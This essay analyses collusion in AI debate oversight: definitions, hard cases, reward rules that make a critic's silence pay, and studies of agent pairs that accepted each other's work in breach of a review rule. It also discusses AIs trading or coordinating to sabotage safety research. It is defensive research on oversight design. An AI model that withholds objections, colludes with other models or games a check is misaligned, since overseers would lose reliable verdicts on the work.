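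The formal definitions in AI research differ mostly over purpose and coordination. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, left out both secrecy and intention. According to a summary by Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, their reasons were that the harm exists without either, and that they did not want to assume artificial systems have intentions. In their definition, a set of strategies π′ is weakly collusive compared with another set π if

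U*ⱼ*(π′) > U*ⱼ*(π) for every colluder *j*, and U*ᵢ*(π′) < U*ᵢ*(π) for every victim *i*

where U is how well each party does. The collusion is strong if, in addition, no party could do better under either π or π′ by changing its own strategy alone. In a debate, the proposer and critic would be the colluders and the judge the victim, with U for the judge measured by accuracy. These inequalities capture purpose and harm, but they would also hold if two debaters happened to profit from the same weakness in the judge independently.

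Rose and colleagues object that U may be undefined because language models may not have coherent preferences. They cite a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. The attack harmed Hugging Face but left no agent worse off and none obviously better off. Rose and colleagues' own definition requires the agents to communicate, directly or indirectly, and then take actions that an outside party considers harmful. Ideally, it would also require the communication to cause the actions, but checking this means rerunning events without the communication, which is not always possible, so they require only a correlation.

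This works less well for debate, where the debaters are supposed to communicate. Suppose the critic doubts 128, the proposer defends it with a mistaken argument, and the critic honestly changes its mind. They have communicated, and the developer may well consider the concession harmful. Even the stronger version, which requires causation, could count this as collusion, since the critic would not have conceded without the proposer's argument. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* uses a still broader definition, in which an agent colludes if interacting with other agents makes it fail in its assigned role. Under that definition, a critic assigned to attack every solution would be colluding if the proposer persuaded it that 704 was right. The purpose condition is hard to verify, but without something like it, the definition would include honest persuasion.

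In Kovařík and Carey's main model, what one debater gains the other loses. Without this assumption, they write, the debaters have incentives to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy: "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". This might happen if both earn a reward when both answers seem good, or if both lose when the debate is inconclusive. Opposed rewards would remove that incentive, but they don't rule out collusion by definition, because the debaters might pursue something other than reward, and their interests in it might not be opposed.

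### Hard cases

Some of the cases in the table below involve collusion and others don't, but several look the same to the judge. In the fourth case, one debater defends the answer 128, and the other defends 127, arguing that at least one of letters 1 to 7 must be left. Both assume that letter 9 is on top of the pile after lunch.

| Case | What the judge sees | Can the transcript settle it? | What else would help | Collusion? |
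|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic concedes to 704, which is correct | The critic finds no error | Only if the judge can verify 704 | An answer key; a different critic that also finds no error | No, the judge is not misled |
| The critic concedes to 128 because it missed the flaw | The critic finds no error | No | Asking the critic separately whether the order 5-9-2 is possible; hidden reasoning that never mentions it | No, there is no coordination |
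| The critic saw the flaw in 128 and stayed silent | The critic finds no error | No | Hidden reasoning that mentions letter 9; showing the critic the same solution under another author's name | Only if proposer and critic rely on each other |
| Both debaters omit the same fact | A real dispute, 128 against 127 | No | Asking each debater separately; a critic from a different model family | Only if each omits it because the other does |
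| The debaters let each other win in turn | One side argues poorly and loses | Not from one debate, though a long series may show a pattern | Records of wins; the loser's hidden reasoning; a new opponent | Yes, if wrong answers win because of it |
| Both argue honestly for 704 but pursue a second aim through the transcript | A sound debate and a correct verdict | Rarely | Hidden reasoning; effects on later readers and verdicts | Not about this question |

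Some protocols do not let the critic concede. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI debaters are told not to abandon their assigned statement, whereas Michael and colleagues let AI debaters accept, challenge or ignore an objection. Forbidding concessions would not make the first three cases easier to tell apart, because a critic that wants to protect 128 and a critic that found nothing wrong can both complain about the layout of the solution instead. If the answer is 704, the rule forces the critic to argue against it.

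The silent critic is the hardest case, because a model can withhold an objection for several reasons. It may expect the judge to misunderstand the point and side with the proposer. It may suspect that 128 is wrong but be unable to explain why, as Saunders and colleagues' models sometimes did. Or it may be favouring the proposer without the proposer's knowledge. This last kind of silence is one-sided, so it does not yet meet the coordination condition. But if it continues during training, the proposer will come to depend on it. If the critic also gains, the two are then colluding, even though neither proposed it.

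If two debaters colluded by taking turns to win, their record would look suspicious only if the pattern were too regular. Two evenly matched, honest debaters would have a (1/2)¹⁹ chance, or about 1 in 524,000, of alternating wins perfectly over 20 debates, so a developer who saw this would have good reason to investigate. But honest debaters of equal skill also win about half the time each, so colluding debaters could share wins in a less regular pattern and produce an ordinary-looking record. To detect this, someone would have to check whether the losing side had a better argument that it did not use.

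The last case shows a limit of the definition. Two debaters might give the judge an accurate account of why the answer is 704 while also trying to influence whoever reads the transcript later. This does not worsen the judge's verdict on the office problem, so the harm condition is not met. If the transcript made the judge more trusting in future debates, the debaters would be colluding with respect to those debates. If the influence served a purpose unrelated to judging, it could still be dangerous, but measuring the judge's accuracy would not detect it.

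### Evidence from outside the transcript

Agents rarely say that they are coordinating. In one test environment where collusion arose without instructions, Rose and colleagues found that agents explicitly stated their coordination in the transcript in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. They also found that detectors developed on models instructed to collude worked only partly on models that began colluding on their own. These agents were not debating, but a judge who reads only the debaters' arguments has the same difficulty detecting unstated coordination.

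Developers can often read a debater's private reasoning. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), language models read a price-setting agent's private reasoning and estimated the probability that the agent was colluding with another. The equivalent evidence in the office problem would be a passage where the critic notices 5-9-2 and decides not to mention it. The absence of such a passage proves little, because the written reasoning may be incomplete. Rose and colleagues also note that this kind of monitoring becomes fragile when training puts pressure on it.

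Kovařík and Carey suggest holding a second debate about whether the debaters argued fairly, though they warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. They also mention setting an exam to test how much a person learned from the debate. Someone who heard a good debate about 128 should be able to answer a similar question about another pile of letters. The exam could show that the debate was uninformative, but not why.

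Experiments on the critic can say more about the cause. A debate between models is easier to repeat than a price war between firms, since the developer can restart it from the same point and change one thing. The developer could show the critic the same solution twice, once as the work of its usual partner and once as the work of an unrelated model, and then ask it directly whether the secretary could type the letters in the order 5-9-2. Each pattern of replies suggests a different explanation:

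- The critic rejects 5-9-2 even when asked directly. It probably does not understand the problem, and the proposer may share its mistake.
- The critic accepts 5-9-2 when asked directly but never raises it by itself. It can check the point but did not look for it, or it had a reason to withhold it from everyone.
- The critic raises 5-9-2 only when it believes that an unrelated model wrote the solution. It is treating its partner differently, which is the strongest of these signs of coordination.

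To show that the coordination is mutual, the developer would also have to pair the proposer with a stricter critic and see whether the proposer stops submitting such answers. None of these results would be conclusive. The critic's replies vary by chance, so the developer would need to test many problems, and a model that recognised the test could behave consistently throughout it. Using a different critic helps check the answer but reveals less about why the original critic didn't report the flaw. The original critic may have missed a flaw that the second one finds, and if the second one finds nothing, both may be missing the same kind of flaw.

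Finding the cause matters because each one needs a different remedy. A critic that lacks skill may improve with training on planted errors. If the critic and proposer share a blind spot, the designer needs a critic trained on different material. If the critic withheld the objection because raising it would have lowered its reward, the designer should change the reward. If the debaters were relying on each other, the designer may also need to change how they are paired. Changing the reward does little about exploration hacking, because the algorithm cannot reinforce a critique that the model never writes. The developer would have to supply examples for the model to imitate. If 704 was the correct answer, penalising the critic for agreeing would only teach it to invent objections.

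## Why opposed rewards discourage collusion, and which reward rules undo this

If a critic notices the flaw in 128 but keeps quiet because silence is rewarded, a developer can try to remove that incentive by setting the debaters' rewards against each other, as Irving and colleagues did in their debate game. The usual way is a *constant-sum reward*, under which the two rewards always add up to the same total, so one debater gains whatever the other loses. Collusion then earns the debaters nothing extra. But this argument depends on several premises besides the fixed total, and some seemingly harmless changes to the reward make collusion rewarding again.

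### The argument premise by premise

There are four premises:

1. The debaters' rewards add up to the same total, whatever the debaters do.
2. Each debater cares only about its own reward.
3. The critic can see the flaw in the answer.
4. If the critic points out the flaw, the judge becomes less likely to accept the answer.

The fixed total rules out any joint gain. A plan that raises the critic's reward by 0.3 must lower the proposer's by 0.3, so a proposer that cares only about reward will not take part. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion requires every colluder to do better than it otherwise would. If U stands for reward and the total is 1, adding the proposer's inequality to the critic's gives the contradiction 1 > 1, so the two cannot collude in this sense. Under the other premises, the critic mentions the flaw because it knows about it, mentioning it raises its reward,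 and it cares only about reward.

Suppose the judge accepts 128 with probability 0.9 if the critic is silent and 0.2 if the critic mentions the order 5-9-2. The proposer's reward, *r*, is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if not, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. On average they earn:

| | Proposer | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic stays silent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Critic mentions 5-9-2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

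The critic gets 0.7 more reward for speaking than for staying silent. Even if the proposer could transfer some of its own reward to the critic in exchange for silence, it would have to transfer at least 0.7, which is all it gains from the silence.

The critic doesn't have to work any of this out. Suppose the training algorithm compares several critiques of the same answer, as GRPO does with answers, and half of them mention 5-9-2. The average reward is 0.45, so the critiques that mention it have an advantage of 0.35 and the others −0.35. The update makes the objection more common. If one model plays both parts, the developer has to make this comparison separately for each part. Adding the proposer's and the critic's rewards would give every debate a score of 1, so every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing.

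Any of the argument's premises can fail. The critic may miss the flaw, or it may have motives other than reward. The judge may misunderstand the objection and become more confident in 128, in which case even a purely competitive critic does better by staying silent. The argument also covers only silence. Opposed rewards do not stop the critic from making false objections to 704.

Even when the debaters' rewards add up to a fixed total, both can expect to gain from the same move, and they act on the rewards they expect. Suppose the judge would accept an answer with probability 0.5, and both debaters consider steering the debate toward a confusing side issue. The proposer expects this to raise the probability to 0.6, while the critic expects it to lower the probability to 0.4. Each expects to gain 0.1, so both go along with it, although at least one is mistaken. Two copies of the same model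 probably disagree in this way less often than two different models would.

A reward for agreement can also easily reverse the incentive to speak. Suppose the developer finds the debates quarrelsome and gives both debaters a bonus *b* whenever they end in agreement. A silent critic now gets 0.1 + *b*, while a critic that mentions 5-9-2 still gets 0.8, so the critic does better by staying silent once *b* is greater than 0.7. The proposer also gets more from the critic's silence, 0.9 + *b* instead of 0.2, and the judge goes back to accepting 128 nine times out of ten.

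### When the debaters meet again

A bonus of 0.7 is large compared with a total reward of 1, and few developers would offer it. But much smaller bonuses can matter if the debaters meet repeatedly. Firms that collude to keep prices high often rely on repetition, since a firm that undercuts the others can expect them to retaliate. Debaters that swap roles could try something similar, each ignoring the other's mistakes and expecting the same in return.

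Suppose two debaters take turns as proposer and critic, every answer has a flaw the critic can see, and the probabilities are the same as before. If both always stay silent, each earns 0.1 as critic and 0.9 as proposer, or 0.5 on average. If both always expose flaws, each earns 0.8 as critic and 0.2 as proposer, which is also 0.5 on average, so they gain nothing by agreeing to stay silent. The judge does much worse when the critics are silent, accepting 90 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent when they speak.

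Now suppose that both have been staying silent, and the current critic considers exposing a flaw. It expects the other debater to retaliate by exposing every flaw from then on, and it would do the same. Compared with continued silence, it gains 0.7 in this round, loses 0.7 as proposer in the next, gains 0.7 in the round after that, and so on. If each round counts *d* times as much as the one before, with *d* between 0 and 1, the total gain is

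0.7 − 0.7*d* + 0.7*d*² − … = 0.7 / (1 + *d*)

This is positive for every value of *d*, so the threat of retaliation never makes silence the better choice. But when the future counts for a lot, the gain is small compared with everything else at stake. As an average per round, weighted in the same way, it is

0.7 × (1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*)

which approaches 0 as *d* approaches 1. A debater that cares about the hundredth debate almost as much as about the next one gives up hardly anything by staying silent.

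The same expression gives the smallest agreement bonus that makes mutual silence worth maintaining, because each silent round now gives *b* more reward than a round in which the critic speaks.

| *d* | Total gain from exposing the flaw | Gain per round, which is also the smallest bonus that outweighs it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.0035 |

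With *d* at 0.99, a bonus of less than half a per cent of the total reward is enough. The developer may not think of it as a bonus. A small penalty on both debaters for each extra round would have the same effect, because the debate is shorter when the critic concedes at once.

How much this matters depends on how the developer trains the models. If training scores each debate only by its own verdict, *d* is effectively 0 and the critic's full 0.7 counts. Higher values of *d* apply to models that remember earlier debates or consider how their behaviour now will affect later ones. Under opposed rewards, such models gain no reward by colluding, but colluding also loses them little, so a slight preference for something other than reward could be enough to make them collude.

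### Rules that give both debaters something to gain

The total does not have to be 1. If both debaters received an extra 5 in every debate regardless of what happened, the critic would still gain 0.7 by speaking. The trouble starts when the total depends on what the debaters do, or when the critic's own payment no longer depends on defeating the answer. In a single debate with the same probabilities, several plausible rules have these effects:

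| Rule | Silent critic earns | Critic that speaks earns | Silence pays better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed rewards | 0.1 | 0.8 | never |
| Both earn a bonus *b* for agreeing | 0.1 + *b* | 0.8 | *b* is above 0.7 |
| The critic pays a charge *k* for objecting | 0.1 | 0.8 − *k* | *k* is above 0.7 |
| A share *s* of the critic's reward depends on the proposer's success instead of its failure | 0.1 + 0.8*s* | 0.8 − 0.6*s* | *s* is above 0.5 |
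| Both earn the proposer's reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | always |

A developer might have a good reason to choose any of these rules. A charge for objecting discourages nitpicking, and a shared reward may encourage the critic to write comments that the proposer can use. The table suggests that small amounts do little harm in a single debate about an obvious flaw. The critic gains 0.7 by objecting there because the judge understands the objection immediately. If an objection lowered the chance of acceptance only from 0.9 to 0.8, the critic would gain 0.1 by raising it, and a bonus or charge slightly above 0.1 would keep the critic silent. These rules therefore first suppress the objections that are hardest to explain, which a weak judge is unlikely to think of without help.

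Penalties for inconclusive debates have a similar effect. Suppose the critic sees a flaw that is hard to put into words. If it stays silent, the judge accepts the answer 90 per cent of the time and rejects it 10 per cent. If it speaks, the judge accepts the answer 35 per cent of the time, rejects it 5 per cent, and cannot decide in the other 60 per cent. The objection is useful because it prevents most of the wrong acceptances, even though it rarely leads to a rejection.

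If an undecided debate is worth half a point to each debater, the critic earns 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35 by speaking and 0.1 by staying silent, so it speaks. If the developer instead gives both debaters nothing when the judge cannot decide, hoping that they will argue more clearly, speaking earns the critic only 0.05. It then stays silent, and the judge accepts the wrong answer 90 per cent of the time. Speaking earns the critic more than silence only if each debater gets more than about 0.08 for an undecided debate. Below that, the critic has a reason to protect the proposer by withholding a justified doubt. Such a penalty might well help human discussions, because people who have to avoid confusing their audience may explain themselves better.

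The developer could keep the total fixed by awarding undecided debates to one side, but either choice has a drawback. If they count as wins for the critic, the critic earns reward for confusing the judge about 704 as well as about 128. If they count as wins for the proposer, the critic earns 0.05 by speaking and is again better off silent. This silence isn't collusion, since the proposer gains exactly what the critic loses and the critic would prefer the judge to understand. A fixed total prevents the two debaters from both gaining at once, but it doesn't guarantee that the critic does better by raising every true objection.

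Splitting the point equally is a compromise. The critic with the hard-to-explain objection still does better by raising it, but a critic can also earn half a point, rather than a whole one, by confusing the judge about 704. The debaters can't gain jointly from a draw, because the half point one gets by avoiding a loss comes from an opponent who would have won. Even so, draws failed in Google DeepMind's trials.

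A developer may also want to reward both debaters when both give good answers. Suppose each debater defends its own wrong answer and earns 1 if the judge finds that answer acceptable, whatever happens to the other. The judge accepts each answer with probability 0.9 if nobody attacks it and 0.2 if the other debater does. A debater no longer gains anything by attacking the other's answer, and doing so can lower its reward if the other attacks in return. Both do best if neither attacks, since each then earns 0.9 on average instead of 0.2. Kovařík and Carey warned of this kind of collusion, in which neither debater exposes the other's errors. Choosing a single winner removes the incentive for it, because one debater can then win only if the other loses.

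### Agents that earned reward together

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied pairs of AI agents that checked each other's work for a shared reward. In each of ten rounds, both agents completed a task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then decided whether to accept the other's result. The rule was to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. But the logs were usually thousands of characters long, and the agents could send only five messages of 200 characters each. The complete log could never arrive, so the rule required them to reject every time.

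The reward favoured accepting. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, who used the same game for a training experiment, give the formula. After each round, both agents received

10 × (number of verdicts that matched whether the work was correct)

An agent that rejected correct work because the log was missing had followed the rule, but it earned nothing for that verdict and saw feedback that the verdict was wrong. Agents remembered earlier rounds and wrote private notes after each one.

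Across ten models, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 93.6 per cent of the ten-round sequences. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, this happened in 66 per cent of all rounds and became the norm in 79 per cent of sequences. The models varied widely. On the ten sequences that Luo and colleagues used for their comparison, Gemma 4 31B accepted this way in 14 per cent of rounds and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85 per cent.

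Luo and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. If the other agent's work is correct with probability *p* and the log is missing, accepting earns 10*p* on average from that verdict and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*). Accepting earns more whenever *p* is above one half. Their model solved about 87 per cent of its tasks, so accepting earned about 8.7 points and rejecting, as the rule requires, earned about 1.3. More capable agents have a stronger incentive to stop checking each other, because following the rule makes them reject correct work more often.

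This calculation also casts doubt on how much of the behaviour was coordinated. An agent gains by accepting regardless of what the other does, so it needs no agreement or expected favour in return. The shared payment also gives each agent a reason to persuade the other to accept, and some agents did negotiate. Rzeczpospolita reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed to accept in 90 per cent of trials, whereas two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each decided to ignore the rule without discussing it in 68 per cent of cases. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent often accepted first and the other followed once it saw the reward.

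Luo and colleagues came close to running the test for mutual reliance described earlier, in which a developer pairs an agent with a stricter partner. An ordinary copy of Qwen3.6-27B accepted without the log in 72.5 per cent of its verdicts when paired with another ordinary copy. When paired with a copy trained to follow the rule, it still did so in 69.0 per cent, a difference well within the range of chance. For this model, at least, accepting without the log did not depend on the partner doing the same. The two agents were responding separately to the same incentive, so their behaviour would not count as collusion under the three conditions. The result may not apply to models that negotiated openly.

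It is also unclear in what sense the verdicts got worse, because most of the work was correct, and agents that accepted everything were therefore right more often than agents that followed the rule. But the pair no longer served as a check on the work. Ordinary copies of Qwen3.6-27B accepted incorrect work in 10.5 per cent of their verdicts, compared with 0.5 per cent for copies trained to follow the rule.

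For debate, the experiment mainly shows that models will abandon a check when their reward favours approval, even if nobody instructs them to, as the argument for opposed rewards predicts. But these agents were not debating before a judge, and Shi, Zhang and Yang gave both agents the same reward in every round, so the 93.6 per cent figure does not show how often debaters with opposed rewards would collude. To find out how much the reward rule matters, researchers would have to run the game again, rewarding each agent for errors it exposed in the other's work.

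Some of the findings also cast doubt on the premise that models care only about reward. According to Rzeczpospolita, when the researchers began to reward agents just for accepting, Gemini 3.7 Flash's acceptance rate fell from 72 per cent to zero. A model that wanted only points would have accepted every time. The newspaper's explanation is that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as helping to judge the work correctly. If so, a model may respond to a reward's apparent purpose as well as its size, and the size alone will not always predict what the model does.

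The points in this game were also only text that the agents read. They did not update the models' weights, as rewards in debate training do. Luo and colleagues' experiment shows how different the two can be. They kept the original points and feedback on display during training, but calculated the weight updates from another reward:

- with the complete log, +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one
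- without the log, 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting

They first considered a more obvious remedy, which was to keep rewarding correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting bad work. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with an additional penalty λ for accepting incorrect work, then accepting without the log still pays unless

λ > (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*)

When 87 per cent of the work is correct, the penalty has to be about 11 times the ordinary reward, and at 95 per cent, 36 times. A developer would have to know how often the agents are right and keep raising the penalty as they improve. Under the reward that Luo and colleagues used, rejecting is better whenever the log is missing, however capable the other agent is.

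Training Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-round games reduced the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent, measured in ten-round games with new tasks. The agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before (86.5 per cent, compared with 87.0). When a longer message limit allowed the log to arrive, they accepted 92.3 per cent of the time, almost the same as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. They still saw feedback calling their rejections wrong, but rarely acted on it.

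So a reviewer can learn to hold out even when the two agents' rewards are not opposed, as these agents did from a reward for having evidence. Luo and colleagues could check for evidence with a program that compared the messages with the log, and could check verdicts against known answers. But in a debate about a question that nobody can answer, no program can tell whether the critic has looked hard enough for a flaw. A constant-sum reward can still be used there, because it depends only on the judge's verdict.

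### The case for cooperative debate

Some researchers think opposed rewards cause a different problem, because a debater rewarded for winning may exaggerate, invent evidence or defend an answer it knows to be wrong, and a weak judge may be unable to follow the dispute. Two recent methods have debaters try to help each other find the truth instead, and both improved judges' accuracy considerably.

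In *Disagreement Resolution*, two strong models begin with different answers and discuss them for up to five rounds. In each round, they look for the *crux*, the specific claim that their disagreement depends on, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a debate in which the models had to defend their original answers. The comparison used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right.

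| What the weak judge had | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| A competitive debate | 49.2% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |

The judges did worse with competitive debates than with arguments from two models that had never seen each other's work. This suggests that competition itself was unhelpful, at least for judges this weak. For one of the two pairs of debaters, Jiang and colleagues also varied the strength of the judge. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points with the stronger ones.

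A judge who always sided with the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent, which makes the 62.1 per cent less impressive. But the difference in accuracy isn't the whole explanation. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions chosen so that each model was right about half the time, Disagreement Resolution still did better than debate in 11 of 12 conditions.

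A more serious concern is that the judge almost never overruled the two models when they agreed. They agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and in tests with GPT-4o mini as judge, it accepted their answer in 605 of 607. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap* and ask for safeguards against "collusive errors". They assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they write that dishonest models would make debate and Disagreement Resolution similarly vulnerable. That seems too generous to their own method, because a dishonest critic in a constant-sum debate can still earn reward by exposing the other side, while two dishonest models under Disagreement Resolution can usually get a wrong answer accepted just by agreeing on it.

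The other method, ColMAD, keeps more of the conflict. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, assigned debaters opposite answers but told them to add evidence their opponent had missed, admit their opponent's valid points and name a possible weakness in their own argument. The task was to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. They scored performance out of 100 with F2, which combines the share of faulty responses caught with the share of flagged responses that were faulty, and gives more weight to catching faulty responses.

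Over ten runs with four pairs of models, ColMAD scored between 12 and 37 points higher than competitive debate. When the two debaters were about equally good, ColMAD beat the better of them working alone by only 2.1 to 2.6 points. When GPT-4o mini had a much weaker partner, ColMAD scored about 1.5 points lower than GPT-4o mini alone. When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o mini, which is closer to how developers train debaters, all the debate methods did worse than the model by itself. ColMAD's lead over competitive debate therefore came mostly from competitive debate doing badly, and much less from cooperation improving on a single model.

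Chen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that competition alone cannot guarantee that a debate improves the judge's verdict. They compare competitive debate to *cheap talk*, an economic model in which people with their own interests send messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. One possible outcome is that the messages carry no information and the judge learns to ignore them. In the office problem, the judge would then accept 128 with probability 0.9 whatever the critic wrote. The critic would gain nothing by mentioning 5-9-2, even though its reward is still the opposite of the proposer's.

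This objection is fair to anyone who thinks opposed rewards are enough, but it applies mainly to claims the judge cannot check. If the judge can verify that the order 5-9-2 is possible, the judge has a reason to pay attention, so the critic has a reason to mention it. The formal comparison is also uneven. Chen and colleagues judge competitive debate by its worst stable outcome and cooperative debate by its best, and they define cooperative debaters as ones that try to give as much information about the truth as they can. Their result that cooperation is at least as good follows largely from these choices.

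Both teams prompted ordinary models to compete or to cooperate, and neither trained debaters on a cooperative reward. The experiments therefore show that asking models to cooperate produces discussions that weak judges find more useful. They don't show what models would learn if cooperation were rewarded over thousands of updates, when they would have time to learn to stay silent if silence earned more reward.

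Training them would require a reward that somebody can calculate. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding each message for the information it gives about the right answer, but a developer could measure this only on questions with known answers, and would have to hope that the debaters remain cooperative on other questions. If the developer instead used the judge's approval as a shared reward, the critic would earn 0.9 by staying silent about letter 9 and 0.2 by mentioning it.

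## Coordination between debaters whose rewards are opposed

Opposed rewards give the critic a reason to expose the flaw in 128 only if its sole goal is its own reward, and training does not guarantee that. The trained model may instead pursue something that tended to accompany high rewards, or a goal it already had before the debates began. If a wrong verdict would serve a goal that both debaters share, that goal works like the agreement bonus in the last section, except that the developer did not choose it and may not know it exists.

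### What two debaters would need in order to coordinate

Imagine that the debaters are reviewing safety research, and both would like the judge to accept one particular wrong answer because it would set the research back. Let *G* be how much its acceptance is worth to each of them, in units where winning the debate is worth 1. As before, the judge accepts the wrong answer with probability 0.9 if the critic is silent and 0.2 if the critic exposes the flaw. On average, the critic gets

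silence: 0.1 + 0.9*G*

exposure: 0.8 + 0.2*G*

The critic does better by staying silent when *G* is above 1, meaning that it values having the wrong answer accepted more than winning the debate. A critic that values the research a little and its reward a lot will still speak.

The proposer has a different problem. A correct answer would have earned it about 0.9 safely, while a wrong one is a gamble on what the critic will do. If the proposer expects silence with probability *q*, it expects the judge to accept the wrong answer with probability 0.2 + 0.7*q*, and submitting it is worthwhile only if

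(0.2 + 0.7*q*)(1 + *G*) > 0.9

| How likely the proposer thinks silence is | Smallest *G* at which it submits the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.08 |
| 100% | any *G* above 0 |

Coordination therefore requires a goal outside the game and some confidence in the other debater. A debater that is confident in the other will propose coordinating even when its outside goal is much weaker than a doubtful debater would need.

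Debaters with different aims could still collude if they can trade. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AIs could make such trades, and that setting them against each other would then stop working. In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while a second AI checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half of everything to any checker that lets its designs through. The checker would agree if it could verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, or about the range of code the designer might plausibly be running. The pair would then act much like a single agent, even though neither cares about what the other wants.

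A trade depends more on trust. If the critic benefits only when the proposer keeps a promise, and the critic thinks this will happen with probability *p*, it stays silent only when *pG* is above 1. At a probability of 0.5, for example, *G* must be above 2. The proposer could avoid this problem by building the critic's share into the answer itself, so that the critic receives it when the answer is accepted.

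This argument stems from a disagreement about the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting always gives a player one point more, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Players who could read each other's minds might avoid this outcome by cooperating only with someone who would cooperate in return. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligent AIs could manage this in a single round. The programmer geohot (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, thinks they could not, because he expects AIs to remain inscrutable matrices of weights and not become formal systems that can be reasoned about.

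The objection has some force when it comes to verifying a commitment, since nobody can currently read a model's intentions reliably from its weights. But the table above shows that the proposer doesn't need proof. If the aim matters to the proposer, a good guess about the other debater is enough, and a model may be able to make one from the other's past behaviour or from knowing how it was trained.

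Debate also differs from the prisoner's dilemma in a way that favours the developer. In the dilemma, two cooperators do better than two defectors, whereas two debaters that always stay silent get the same average reward, 0.5, as two that always expose flaws. Debaters that wanted only reward would therefore gain nothing from reading each other's code. Yudkowsky accepts that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he thinks that producing such goals would take far more control over what a model wants than current training provides. A constant-sum reward scheme makes only the rewards opposed, so the case for debate depends on whether training on them also gives the models opposed goals, at least while they are debating.

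Eric Drexler is more optimistic. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI, and concludes that developers can readily avoid collusion among systems that only answer questions. He argues that colluders have to depend on one another, which becomes harder as there are more of them and as they differ more in what they know and do.

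Extra critics help less when their decisions are correlated. Suppose each of five critics has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a flaw. The chance that at least one exposes it is about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵) if they decide independently, but only 30 per cent if they are copies that always decide alike. Ordinary debate has only two participants, often with the same weights, so it meets almost none of Drexler's conditions. His argument supports using many different critics much more than training one model against itself.

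Drexler also objected that ruling out a whole family of safety methods should require something close to a theorem, not just an appeal to the cleverness of future AIs. Yudkowsky had no formal proof. He conceded that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted they could do anything useful enough to prevent a disaster caused by stronger ones. This concession matters to a developer deciding how to train the next model, because the two men then disagree mainly about how capable the debaters can become before opposed rewards stop working.

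There is little sign of agreement on the wider issue of whether current human institutions can align superhuman AI, meaning get it to pursue what people intend. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a public debate between Yudkowsky and Irving in August 2026. Yudkowsky expected the task to be beyond these institutions. Irving, one of the inventors of the debate method, indicated strong disagreement.

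### One model on both sides

Copies of one model can coordinate more easily than Yudkowsky's two strangers, because each can predict the other from what it would do in the other's place, without examining the other's code. The prediction is imperfect because the copies have different instructions and models choose their words partly at random. But a proposer that predicts its critic correctly nine times out of ten is already near the bottom of the table.

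Whether copies also share an aim depends on what they want. If each wants the highest reward for itself in this debate, they are in conflict, since one can win only if the other loses. If both want the research project to fail, they want the same thing. A critic might also care about the reward its copy receives. If it values the proposer's reward at *w* times its own, it does better by staying silent when

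*G* > 1 − *w*

When *w* is 0, this reduces to the earlier condition that *G* be above 1. When *w* is 1, the critic treats its copy's reward as interchangeable with its own. The two rewards add up to 1 whatever it does, so they give it no reason to speak or to stay silent, and even a very weak outside aim is enough to determine which it does. A constant-sum reward is therefore least effective when *w* is 1.

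However, the training algorithm responds to what the critic writes and the reward it receives, not its motives. As long as the algorithm compares critiques only with other critiques, those that expose a flaw still score higher than those that don't, so the update makes exposing flaws more likely even if the model was inclined to stay silent. The critiques in each comparison also need to concern the same answer. Otherwise, a critic given an easy target would do well whatever it wrote, and the algorithm would partly reinforce luck.

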